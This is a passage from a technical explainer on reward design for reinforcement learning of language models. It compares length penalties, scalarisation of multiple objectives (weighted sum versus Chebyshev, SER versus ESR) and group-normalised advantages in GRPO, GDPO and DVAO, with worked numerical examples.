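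PEARL's model averaged 69.7% across eight benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for the untrained model with the same tools and turn limit. That gain reflects the whole training recipe, so it is little evidence of whether 0.1 and 0.2 were the best bonuses. Some developers avoid choosing bonus sizes by using a gated reward, which gives no credit for format unless the answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* recommends this approach.

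### Five ways to reward a shorter answer

Length has no natural scoring scale, and developers have tried many formulas for turning it into a reward. In the formulas below, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the answer's length in tokens, and T is a length limit or target.

**Hard truncation** stops every rollout at the limit. An unfinished answer earns nothing, however promising it was:

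$$R=\begin{cases}y & L\le T\\ 0 & L>T\end{cases}$$

A length threshold can encourage short answers without cutting off long ones. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let the policy finish long answers and gave every correct answer a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it was within the length limit.

A linear penalty charges for every token:

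$$R=y-\alpha\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

Here Lmax is the longest answer allowed and α sets the strength of the penalty. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) recommends a small α so that length does not distort the reward too much.

The target can also be part of the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, appended an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each question, with a different random target each time. They used two rewards:

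$$R_{\text{Exact}}=y-\alpha\,\lvert T-L\rvert\qquad R_{\text{Max}}=y\cdot\text{clip}\big(\alpha(T-L)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big)$$

L1-Exact penalises answers that are shorter or longer than the target length. L1-Max treats the target as a soft maximum, so a correct answer that slightly exceeds it still earns some reward.

Finally, the policy's own answers can set the standard. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compared each answer with the shortest and longest in its group:

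$$m=0.5-\frac{L-L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}}-L_{\text{shortest}}}$$

The Kimi Team used a length reward that ranges from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A correct answer always has this added to its reward, but a wrong answer has it added only when it is negative, so a wrong answer earns nothing for being short. The team began training without the length reward and switched it on later, because it could slow early learning.

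The table applies these formulas to the four rollouts from the earlier example, with lengths of 3,000, 5,000, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. The first two are correct. The linear penalty uses α = 1 and a maximum of 10,000 tokens, and both L1 rewards use α = 0.0003, the value that Aggarwal and Welleck chose for L1-Exact.

| Reward | 1: right, 3,000 | 2: right, 5,000 | 3: wrong, 1,000 | 4: wrong, 4,000 | Ranking | Advantage of rollout 2 |
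|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 = 2 > 3 = 4 | +1.00 |
| Truncation at 4,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 > 2 = 3 = 4 | −0.58 |
| Threshold at 4,000 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 > 2 > 3 = 4 | +0.58 |
| Linear penalty | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 1 > 2 > 3 > 4 | +0.73 |
| L1-Exact, target 4,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0 | 1 = 2 > 4 > 3 | +0.87 |
| L1-Exact, target 1,000 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.9 | 1 > 3 > 2 > 4 | −0.05 |
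| L1-Max, target 4,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 > 2 > 3 = 4 | −0.15 |
| Relative to the group (Kimi k1.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 > 2 > 3 > 4 | +0.39 |

Rollout 2, which is correct but 1,000 tokens over the limit, best shows how the methods differ. Truncation treats it the same as a wrong answer, whereas the threshold still reinforces it. Under L1-Max it ranks second but has a negative advantage because its reward is below the group's mean. With a target of 1,000 tokens, L1-Exact gives it a lower reward than a wrong answer of the requested length. At this α, missing the target by 3,333 tokens lowers the reward as much as a wrong answer does.

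### What the length rewards did in training

Truncating answers during training makes them much shorter, but it reduces accuracy most on difficult problems. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with limits of 8,192 and 4,096 tokens. The 8,192-token limit reduced the average answer length on four maths benchmarks from 10,177 tokens to 2,915 and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. On AIME, where more than 75% of the original answers exceeded that limit, accuracy fell by 4.1 points. The 4,096-token limit lowered AIME accuracy by 9.7 points.

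The linear penalty has a less obvious flaw when every answer in a group is wrong. Only length then separates the rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels α, so the shortest wrong answer gets a large positive advantage even if the penalty is tiny. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem for any secondary reward and gives it as a reason to use binary rewards where possible. According to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), length penalties under GRPO frequently lead to a sudden collapse in answer length, and accuracy drops with it.

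Applying the length term only to correct answers removes the incentive to give short wrong answers. The threshold bonus, L1-Max and the length penalty in the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) all do this. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales the reward according to length instead of subtracting a fixed penalty. *LACONIC* (2026) treats length as a constraint, with a penalty that adapts to a token budget.

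L1 controlled length unusually well. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 700 steps with L1-Exact, using length targets from 100 to 4,000 tokens, and then for 120 steps with L1-Max. On maths benchmarks, average length was within about 3% of the target, although long and short answers could cancel out in that average. On subjects outside the training data, the error was 20–40%. L1-Exact was about one point less accurate than the same model trained without length targets, and L1-Max was as accurate as that model.

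The method may be harder to train with long answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that L1-Max's reward rose steadily with a 4,096-token context but fluctuated with 16,384, where each part of the range of length targets is sampled less often. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean model trained with only five length targets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, to speed up learning.

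Length rewards that compare each answer with others in its group don't require a target length, but they keep favoring shorter answers, however short the answers already are. Under Kimi k1.5's formula, the shortest answer in a group gets the full bonus if it is correct, whether it has 200 tokens or 10,000. With another reward of this type, Liu, Zhou and colleagues saw training accuracy fall at first while the total reward rose, because the policy was writing overly short answers to easy questions.

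### DLER and the case for simple truncation

These comparisons suggest that the formula matters a great deal. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argued in *DLER* that much of the damage blamed on length penalties came from the optimisation. They kept plain truncation at 4,000 tokens and changed three other parts of GRPO.

Truncation makes rewards noisier, so DLER subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch. On AIME, this raised accuracy by around 3% compared with GRPO at a similar length. DLER also raises the upper clipping limit from the usual 1.2 to 1.28. The old limit cut off the gradient for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

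DLER's last change addresses groups of rollouts that give no training signal because they all earn the same reward. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts earned zero on nearly half of the prompts, mainly because they were too long. Later, all 16 earned the full reward on nearly 40% of prompts. DLER discards both kinds of group and samples more prompts until the batch is full. With this change, answers shortened quickly and then grew again to use the 4,000 tokens, whereas in earlier runs they had settled at around 2,000.

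| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Average tokens, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 84.3% | 29.8% | 44.1% | 10,499 |
| After DLER | 87.0% | 34.4% | 48.3% | 2,466 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.6% | 55.4% | 58.2% | 7,747 |
| After DLER | 94.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 2,405 |

DLER then kept the repaired optimisation and replaced truncation with L1-Max, the threshold bonus or a cosine penalty. The resulting models gave either shorter, less accurate answers or longer, more accurate ones, so changing the penalty traded accuracy against length without improving the trade-off. Truncation took the least compute to train because its rollouts stop at the limit, while the other penalties need the complete answer. The comparison covered one 7-billion-parameter model and three maths benchmarks, which is enough to make truncation a sensible default but not to show that no other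 penalty could do better.

DLER was less successful where the training data did not match the model. With public data, it shortened the answers of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a stronger model, by 55%, but AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The team then added only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model. This raised accuracy to 66.7% and kept answers 46% shorter than before training. This step needs no further training, which makes it attractive to developers with little data.

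### Letting each question set the direction

All the penalties so far favour short answers or a fixed target length, but some questions need more reasoning. *DeepCompress* (2025) rewards shorter answers on easy questions and longer ones on hard questions. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that difficulty is a poor guide to how long an answer should be. They sampled 64 answers per question and found that length made little difference to accuracy when the model nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Length mattered mainly on questions that the model solved 25–75% of the time, where accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study with a similar result, in which very short and very long answers to the same question were both less likely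 to be correct.

Their method, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), uses the rollouts that GRPO has already sampled. For each question, the program sorts the group by length, splits it into a shorter and a longer half, and compares their accuracy. The reward is

$$R=y+d\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they are equal. In the four-rollout example, each half contains one correct answer, so d is 0 and length has no effect. If the 3,000-token answer had been wrong and the 4,000-token one right, d would have been +1. When all the answers are wrong, d is always 0, which avoids the linear penalty's habit of reinforcing the shortest failure. It is also 0 when all are right, so CARE doesn't shorten answers to questions the model has mastered, where the savings might be safest.

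He et al. trained three Qwen3 models on the MATH dataset, with 16 rollouts per question. The figures below are averages over AIME 2025, AIME 2026, HMMT 2026 (another competition) and MATH500.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, correctness only | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens |
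| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

CARE also beat two methods that adjust the length penalty by difficulty, on both average accuracy and length. But most of the shortening did not come from CARE's length term. For the 4B model, GRPO with a correctness reward alone achieved 79% of CARE's reduction in length, probably because training truncated answers at 6,144 tokens.

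The sign is also less reliable in small groups, which makes the method noisier. When He and colleagues recalculated d from only four of the 16 rollouts, its sign matched the full group's about 90% of the time for the 4B model. Most of those matches must have been zeros, because when the full group's d was not zero, four rollouts gave the same sign only 51% of the time. Eight rollouts gave the same sign 74% of the time.

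CARE's gains in both accuracy and length seem to conflict with DLER's finding that penalties only move models along the frontier between the two. The experiments do not resolve this conflict, since He and colleagues used GRPO's ordinary normalisation and clipping and did not compare CARE with DLER. Adding CARE's length term to DLER's repaired optimisation would test directly whether the term still improves both.

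## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum of rewards reach?

The usual way to combine a correctness reward with a length reward is a weighted sum,

$$R=w\,r_1+(1-w)\,r_2$$

where r₁ is the reward for correctness, r₂ the reward for length, and w the share of the weight that goes to correctness. Researchers call this linear scalarisation. Averaging the weighted sum over many answers gives the same result as weighting the averages, so training searches for the policy whose average rewards have the highest weighted sum. (GRPO's normalisation can distort the weights, which this section leaves aside.) Some policies never come out on top, whatever the weights.

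### A policy that no weights select

Suppose that training could produce only three policies:

| Policy | Correct | Short enough | Score, w = 0.4 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.475 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Neither A nor C dominates B, because B is short enough more often than A and correct more often than C. But no value of w makes B score higher than both, because B scores higher than A only if w is below 0.467 and higher than C only if w is above 0.529.

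A chart with correctness on the horizontal axis and shortness on the vertical axis shows why. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. A higher score moves the line up and to the right, and the best policy is the last one it touches. B lies just below the straight line from A to C, in a dent in the Pareto front, so for any weights, the moving line reaches A or C after it passes B. If B's answers were short enough 51% of the time instead of 45%, B would lie above the line from A to C, and equal weights would select it.

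Someone might well prefer a policy that no weighted sum would select. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with some of both. The owner may choose the mixed site to keep different clients happy, even if it yields too little for any weighted sum to favour it.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

An alternative is to start from an ideal point and ask how far each policy falls short of it. The ideal point combines the best available value on each objective, here (0.9, 0.9), which none of the three policies reaches. Chebyshev scalarisation (often spelled Tchebycheff) picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

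$$\min_{\pi}\ \max\big\{\,w\,(z_1-J_1),\ (1-w)\,(z_2-J_2)\,\big\}$$

Here z is the ideal point, and J₁ and J₂ are the average rewards of policy π. With equal weights, A falls short by 0.8 on length and C by 0.8 on correctness, or 0.4 each after weighting. B wins because its larger shortfall is only 0.45, or 0.225 after weighting. It also wins for every other w between 0.36 and 0.67.

On the chart, points with the same Chebyshev score form a right angle, whose corner can reach into a dent that a straight line would pass over. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that suitable Chebyshev weights exist for every policy on the Pareto front, even if policies must be deterministic, always responding to a given situation in the same way.

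The basic formula counts only the largest shortfall, so a dominated policy can tie with the policy that dominates it. Roijers and colleagues give a version that breaks such ties by adding a tiny multiple of the total shortfall. A smooth version replaces the maximum with an approximation that is easier to optimise with gradients.

Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find the policies. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarisation in small test environments. The weighted sum missed solutions in the dents in the front, even with eleven different weightings. Chebyshev scalarisation also left considerable gaps, but an algorithm that compares options by Pareto dominance found most of the front.

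### Mixing policies fills the dent

B's problem disappears if policies can be random. Suppose that a program tosses a coin for each prompt and answers with A on heads and C on tails. Its average rewards are

$$0.5\times(0.9,\,0.1)+0.5\times(0.1,\,0.9)=(0.5,\,0.5)$$

This mixture is correct as often as B and is short enough more often, so it dominates B. Any mixture that uses A between 50% and 56% of the time also dominates B.

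The same calculation works for any two policies. By changing the odds of the coin, a developer can reach every point on the straight line between their averages, so the set of achievable averages is convex, meaning it has no dents. Qiu and colleagues proved that if all stochastic (random) policies are allowed and there are finitely many situations and actions, the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. In that case, every policy on the Pareto front has the highest weighted sum for some set of positive weights.

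In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) found the same geometry for costs averaged over a long run. Each corner of their polytope corresponds to a deterministic policy. They also showed that if a user's preferences are nonlinear but always favour improvement, the best policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies, where K is the number of objectives.

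A language model can reproduce the mixture without an external coin flip by giving each next token a weighted average of the probabilities that A and C would give it. The weights start at 50:50 and shift towards whichever policy was more likely to have written the text so far.

This explains why papers seem to contradict one another about weighted sums. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) correctly states that linear scalarisation provably fails to capture non-convex regions of the Pareto front, but the front has no such regions if every stochastic policy is available. The paper also points out that the mapping from a model's parameters to its average rewards is highly non-convex. This makes the best policy harder to find, but does not by itself make the front non-convex.

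A weighted sum can reach a mixture of A and C only as one of many tied options. With equal weights, A, C and every mixture of them score exactly 0.5. At w = 0.51, A alone scores highest, and at w = 0.49, C alone does. Qiu and colleagues describe a nearly identical case and conclude that Chebyshev scalarisation gives more control. In the example with A and C, a Chebyshev weight of 0.5 selects the even mixture, and a weight of 0.6 selects the one that uses A 60% of the time.

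The other drawback is inconsistency. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives the example of a spaceship making a delivery. One deterministic route succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average, but no weighted sum selects it. Choosing at random between a fast, risky route and a slow, safe one does better on both counts, with 90.25% success in 13.2 units. However, the fast route takes 8.5 units and the slow one takes 22, and Vamplew and colleagues note that a more consistent outcome may be preferable. Roijers and colleagues go further, saying that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be unethical.

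### How real training departs from the theory

The convexity result assumes that the model can represent every mixture, that training finds the best policy for the chosen weights, and that the finished model samples its answers the same way it did during training. It also requires finitely many situations and actions, which is easy to meet because a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many answers.

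**Finite networks.** A real network has a limited number of parameters, shared across all prompts, so it might be able to imitate either A or C well but not an exact mixture of the two. The set of averages it can reach may then have dents. The proof does not cover this case, so the size of any dents for a real language model has to be measured.

Developers can also remove the randomness by having the finished model always choose its most probable token. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests policies deterministically on resource-allocation problems, some with non-convex fronts, and uses smooth Chebyshev scalarisation to approximate those fronts. Removing the randomness may matter less for language models, because their rewards are averaged over many prompts. A deterministic model could get close to (0.5, 0.5) by answering half of the prompts as A would and the other half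 as C would.

**Local optimisation.** Training makes small changes that raise the current score and may never reach the policy with the highest score. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of combining objectives, including a weighted sum and smooth Chebyshev. They rewarded small models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on maths problems.

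With a weighted sum, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base rose to about 50% and then fell to 36% as the other two scores improved. The same model reached 53.5% when trained on accuracy alone. Chebyshev ended at 44%, after dropping at least ten points from its peak. Its answers were three to four times as long as those of a method that ended at 42%. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the weighted sum lost 20 points from its peak and was the only one of the nine methods to decline this way.

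A dent in the front is probably not the main reason for that loss. Lu and Jiang also tested a weighted sum that increases the weight on accuracy during training when accuracy appears to be falling behind. This version lost only four points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and ended with the highest accuracy of any method, at 65%. A weighted sum could therefore reach a more accurate policy, but training with fixed weights did not stay there. These comparisons come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

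**The KL penalty.** The penalty for moving away from the reference model changes the problem in a helpful way. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, showed that, under certain conditions, it leaves exactly one best policy for each set of weights, and that varying the weights covers the whole front. For a choice between two answers, their formula is simple. Suppose that one answer is correct but too long, the other is short but wrong, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The best policy then gives the correct answer with probability

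$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2w-1)/\beta}}$$

With β = 0.04, the value used in DeepSeekMath, this probability is 50% at w = 0.5, 62% at w = 0.51 and 92% at w = 0.55. Almost all of the trade-offs are squeezed into a narrow range of weights. With β = 0.001, as in DeepSeek-R1, the probability is already 88% at w = 0.501. (The formula applies to raw rewards, so GRPO's normalisation would change these figures.)

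The KL penalty breaks the tie at equal weights in favour of whatever the reference model did. If the reference model gave the correct answer 90% of the time, the best policy at w = 0.5 would do so too. The theorem also subtracts the KL penalty from each objective, so a policy on the resulting front might still be dominated if only the rewards counted.

Jiang, Huang and Chen tested evenly spaced weights on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the facts. The resulting models were spread unevenly along the front, with the largest gap between neighbours about six times the smallest. A developer who tries a few round-number weights can therefore miss a large part of the front, even if the front has no dents.

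### What averages hide

So far, every comparison has used average rewards, which do not determine joint success, the share of answers that pass both checks. Consider two policies at opposite extremes:

| Policy | Both | Only correct | Only short | Neither | Average rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | (0.5, 0.5) |
| E | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | (0.5, 0.5) |

D's joint success is 50% and E's is zero, but their averages are identical. A weighted sum therefore gives them the same average score for any weights. Chebyshev scalarisation of the averages cannot separate them either, and neither dominates the other.

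With the coin toss between A and C, at most 10% of answers can be both correct and short enough, because only 10% of A's answers are short enough and only 10% of C's are correct. For B, that share could be as high as 45%. The mixture dominates B on the two averages but may be far worse for a developer who needs both properties in the same answer.

### Scalarising before or after averaging

The way out is to combine the rewards within each answer before taking the average. Let u be a utility function, which turns a reward vector into a single number that reflects what the user wants. Researchers distinguish two goals:

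$$\text{SER}=u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}]\big)\qquad\qquad \text{ESR}=\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{r})\big]$$

The scalarised expected return (SER) averages the rewards and then applies the utility function, while the expected scalarised return (ESR) applies the utility function to each outcome and then averages the results. The two are always equal for a weighted sum, but they can rank policies differently when the utility function is non-linear.

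The choice depends on whether the user cares about the long-run average (SER) or about each outcome (ESR). Hayes and colleagues illustrate SER with a commuter whose employer is flexible about starting times, so being late now and then is fine as long as the commuter is usually on time. Vamplew and colleagues illustrate ESR with a patient who will undergo a treatment only once and has to live with the result. In their spaceship example, the captain wants at least an 88% chance of success. Under SER, the average over many trips has to meet that threshold, which permits some risk. Under ESR, every trip has to meet it, so the ship must always take the slow, safe route.

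For language models, a limit on the average cost of running a service is naturally an SER goal, while a requirement that each answer be usable is an ESR goal.

If the utility function is the product of the two rewards, it is 1 when an answer passes both checks and 0 otherwise. Under ESR, its average is exactly the joint success rate, 50% for D and 0% for E. Under SER, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both. The two versions are related by

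$$\mathbb{E}[r_1r_2]=\mathbb{E}[r_1]\,\mathbb{E}[r_2]+\text{Cov}(r_1,r_2)$$

The covariance measures whether the two properties tend to occur in the same answers. It is +0.25 for D and −0.25 for E, and a method that uses only the averages cannot compute it. Under ESR, a mixture of policies cannot have a higher joint success rate than its better component, because its rate is the average of its components' rates.

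ESR suits GRPO because GRPO already uses one number per rollout. The program multiplies the verifiers' results and trains on the product like any other reward. The all-pass reward for unit tests applies the same idea to one requirement with many checks. When rewards are 0 or 1, taking the smallest gives the same result as multiplying them. Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights and an ideal point of (1, 1) therefore also maximises joint success when applied to each answer separately.

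A non-linear SER goal is harder to train for because the program has to estimate the policy's average returns, which change during training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several non-linear scalarisations that were promising in theory but failed in practice with PPO. One attempted fix used the returns from individual runs, which added more variance than clipping could control.

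Tasks with several steps offer a third possibility, which *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) calls returns of scalarised rewards. The program applies the utility function at each step and adds up the results. This makes sense if a combination is bad the moment it occurs, such as a robot moving fast while close to a person. It can fail badly when a model meets the requirements at different times. Suppose the utility function multiplies a format reward by a correctness reward. If an agent earns one reward on one turn and the other on another, the product is zero on both turns, even though the complete rollout meets both requirements. The program should therefore total each reward over the whole rollout and then multiply the totals.

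The main drawback of multiplying rewards is a sparser signal. Suppose that 20% of answers are correct, 20% are short enough, and the two are independent. Only 4% of answers then pass both checks, and 52% of groups of 16 contain no passing answer and so contribute nothing to training. A weighted sum would give nearly all of those groups a usable signal, although part of that signal would reward short wrong answers.

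A gated reward, such as r₁ + r₁r₂, is a compromise. If r₁ is correctness, it gives one point for a correct answer and a second point if that answer is also short enough. D then averages 1 point and E averages 0.5, and only about 3% of the groups in the example would have no correct answer to learn from. The drawback is that brevity counts only when the answer is correct, so a short wrong answer gets nothing. That suits a developer who has no use for such answers, but not one who values brevity for its own sake.

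## What happens when several rewards are normalised within a group of answers?

A reward's influence on training depends on both the weight the developer gives it and how much it varies within a group of answers to the same prompt. The variation matters because the policy learns only from differences between those answers. GRPO's normalisation step, which the previous section left aside, makes this dependence easy to calculate.

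### The effective weight of a reward

Suppose reward k has weight wₖ, and its mean and standard deviation within the group are μₖ and σₖ. If it were the only reward, a rollout that scored rₖ would get the usual GRPO advantage, Aₖ = (rₖ − μₖ)/σₖ.

With several rewards, GRPO standardises their weighted sum instead. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each reward still loses its own mean, but all of them now share one divisor, the standard deviation of the total:

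$$A_{\text{sum}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k(r_k-\mu_k)}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}=\sum_k\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}\,A_k$$

The last step only replaces rₖ − μₖ with σₖAₖ. Reward k therefore has an effective weight of wₖσₖ/σ_sum, its chosen weight times its standard deviation in the group, divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity in one of its proofs.

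For a check that returns 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group that passes. It is 0.5 when half of the answers pass and zero when all or none do. For example, if two answers in a group of 16 are correct and eight are short enough, including one of the correct ones, the standard deviation is 0.33 for correctness, 0.50 for length and 0.60 for the total. If both chosen weights are 1, the effective weights are 0.55 for correctness and 0.83 for length, so length has about one and a half times as much influence as correctness.

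The answer that is both correct and short gets an advantage of +2.29. The correct answer that is too long gets +0.63, and so does each of the seven wrong answers that are short enough. Together, the seven wrong answers get more positive advantage (+4.4) than the two correct ones (+2.9).

The balance between the rewards changes between prompts and during training. If 15 of the 16 answers were short enough, the standard deviation of the length reward would be only 0.24, and correctness would have more influence than length.

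Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a related result for very large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated and have equal weights, the correlation between a reward and the final advantage is σₖ/σ_sum, the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the summed rewards. GRPO therefore follows the most variable reward most closely. A reward's range matters because one that runs from −3 to 3 can have a standard deviation of 3, six times the maximum for one that runs from 0 to 1.

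### Different groups, same advantages

Liu and colleagues developed GDPO to solve another problem with standardising the total. Suppose a group has two answers, and each of two checks is worth one point. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, because standardising only two totals preserves nothing but their order. (The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by G − 1, as Liu and colleagues do. The rest of this section divides by G.) Liu and colleagues argue that an answer that passes both checks should produce a stronger update than one that passes a single check.

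The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO. The advantages are then ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1, and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2. Within a group, however, this only rescales the advantages. Answers with the same total still get the same advantage, and the ratio between the rewards' effective weights stays the same.

### Standardising each reward separately

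MO-GRPO and GDPO both standardise before adding. GDPO has three steps:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives a separate advantage Aₖ.
2. Multiply each separate advantage by its weight and add them up.
3. Take these sums for all the rollouts in the batch, which covers many prompts, subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation.

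MO-GRPO stops after the second step and uses equal weights. GDPO's third step, batch normalisation, keeps the advantages at a similar size however many rewards there are.

In the two-rollout example, standardising each reward separately gives advantages of ±0.71 when the better answer passes one check and ±1.41 when it passes both. The table for the group of 16 divides the separately standardised advantages by 1.41 so that both columns have the same spread.

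| Answer | Number in group | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from separate standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | +2.29 | +2.58 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | +0.63 | +1.16 |
| Wrong but short | 7 | +0.63 | +0.44 |
| Wrong and too long | 7 | −1.04 | −0.97 |

The correct but overlong answer now ranks above the short wrong ones, and the two correct answers have a larger total advantage (+3.7) than the seven short wrong ones (+3.1).

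Ichihara and colleagues proved that with K uncorrelated rewards, each one has the same correlation with the final advantage, 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.45 for five. They also proved that changing a reward's scale does not change how the method ranks answers. This helps when a developer combines a neural score with a formula and does not know their typical ranges, but it also cancels any weighting set through the size of a reward. In PEARL, Lu and colleagues gave small format bonuses of 0.1 and 0.2, and standardising each reward separately would have given each bonus as much influence as correctness. A developer who wants format to count for less has to apply the weight to the advantage in the second step.

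### The cost of rare failures

Under separate standardisation, passing a check instead of failing it raises an answer's advantage by 1/σₖ. In a group of 16, the gain is 2 when half of the answers pass, 3.0 when two pass, and 4.1 when only one passes or only one fails. The gain is therefore largest for whichever check splits the group least evenly, which could be an easy one that almost every answer passes.

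The four rollouts from the first section show the difference.

| Rollout | Sum, standardised | Sum, mean subtracted only | Each reward standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: passes everything | +1.41 | +1.00 | +2.15 |
| 2: correct and tagged, too long | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 3: wrong, but tagged and short | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 4: wrong and untagged, but short | −1.41 | −1.00 | −2.15 |

Separate standardisation breaks the tie between rollouts 2 and 3 in favour of the wrong answer. Only one answer in the group is too long, so being too long lowers an answer's score by 2.31, while being wrong lowers it by 2. Liu and colleagues use almost the same example to explain what is wrong with GRPO in a plain-language summary of their paper.

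GDPO still leaves some groups of rollouts tied. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one check and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. They write that GDPO would give these rollouts non-zero advantages. With equal weights the advantages are in fact zero, because each rollout's second score is 1 minus its first, which makes the two standardised advantages cancel.

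When each check is standardised separately, a single failure among G answers gets an advantage of −√(G − 1) for that check. For a group of 16, this is −3.87 (or −3.75 if the variance is computed by dividing by G − 1). Suppose eight of the 16 answers are correct, and one of those eight lacks a tag while all the others have the right format. The untagged correct answer gets +1 for correctness and −3.87 for format, a total of −2.87. Each wrong answer gets −1 for correctness and +0.26 for format, a total of −0.74. Standardising the sum of the rewards would have given all nine of these answers −0.88. If the tag was there and the parser missed it, training penalises a correct, properly formatted answer more than any other in the group.

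Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with noisy rewards, the minimum random error in a prompt's gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the noise is the same, this minimum is about four times as high when one answer in 16 fails as when half do.

When rewards are simply summed and the main reward is equal for every answer in a group, normalisation scales a small secondary reward, such as the format bonuses and length penalties described earlier, up to full strength. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small reward for each step of a task produced advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9 when every attempt in a group had failed. Standardising each reward separately brings a secondary reward to full strength in every group where it varies.

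### DVAO is a weighted sum with another divisor

Jiang and colleagues object that GDPO's weights are fixed and that it treats the rewards in isolation. Their method, Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization (DVAO), also starts from separate advantages but gives them weights that depend on the group:

$$A_{\text{DVAO}}=\sum_k\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}\,A_k$$

They describe this as giving more weight to rewards with a strong learning signal and less to noisy ones. But σₖAₖ is just rₖ − μₖ, so the standard deviations in the numerator disappear:

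$$A_{\text{DVAO}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k(r_k-\mu_k)}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}\,A_{\text{sum}}$$

DVAO uses the same weighted sum of rewards as GRPO but a different divisor. This multiplies all of GRPO's advantages in a group by the same number, so it cannot reorder answers, break ties or shift influence from one reward to another. In the four-rollout example, DVAO's advantages are +0.73, 0, 0 and −0.73.

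DVAO does give a prompt less effect on the policy when its rewards conflict. The multiplier is 1 if the rewards rise and fall together and shrinks as they conflict more. It is 0.72 for the group of 16, where the two rewards are uncorrelated, and would be close to zero if nearly all the short answers were wrong and nearly all the long ones right.

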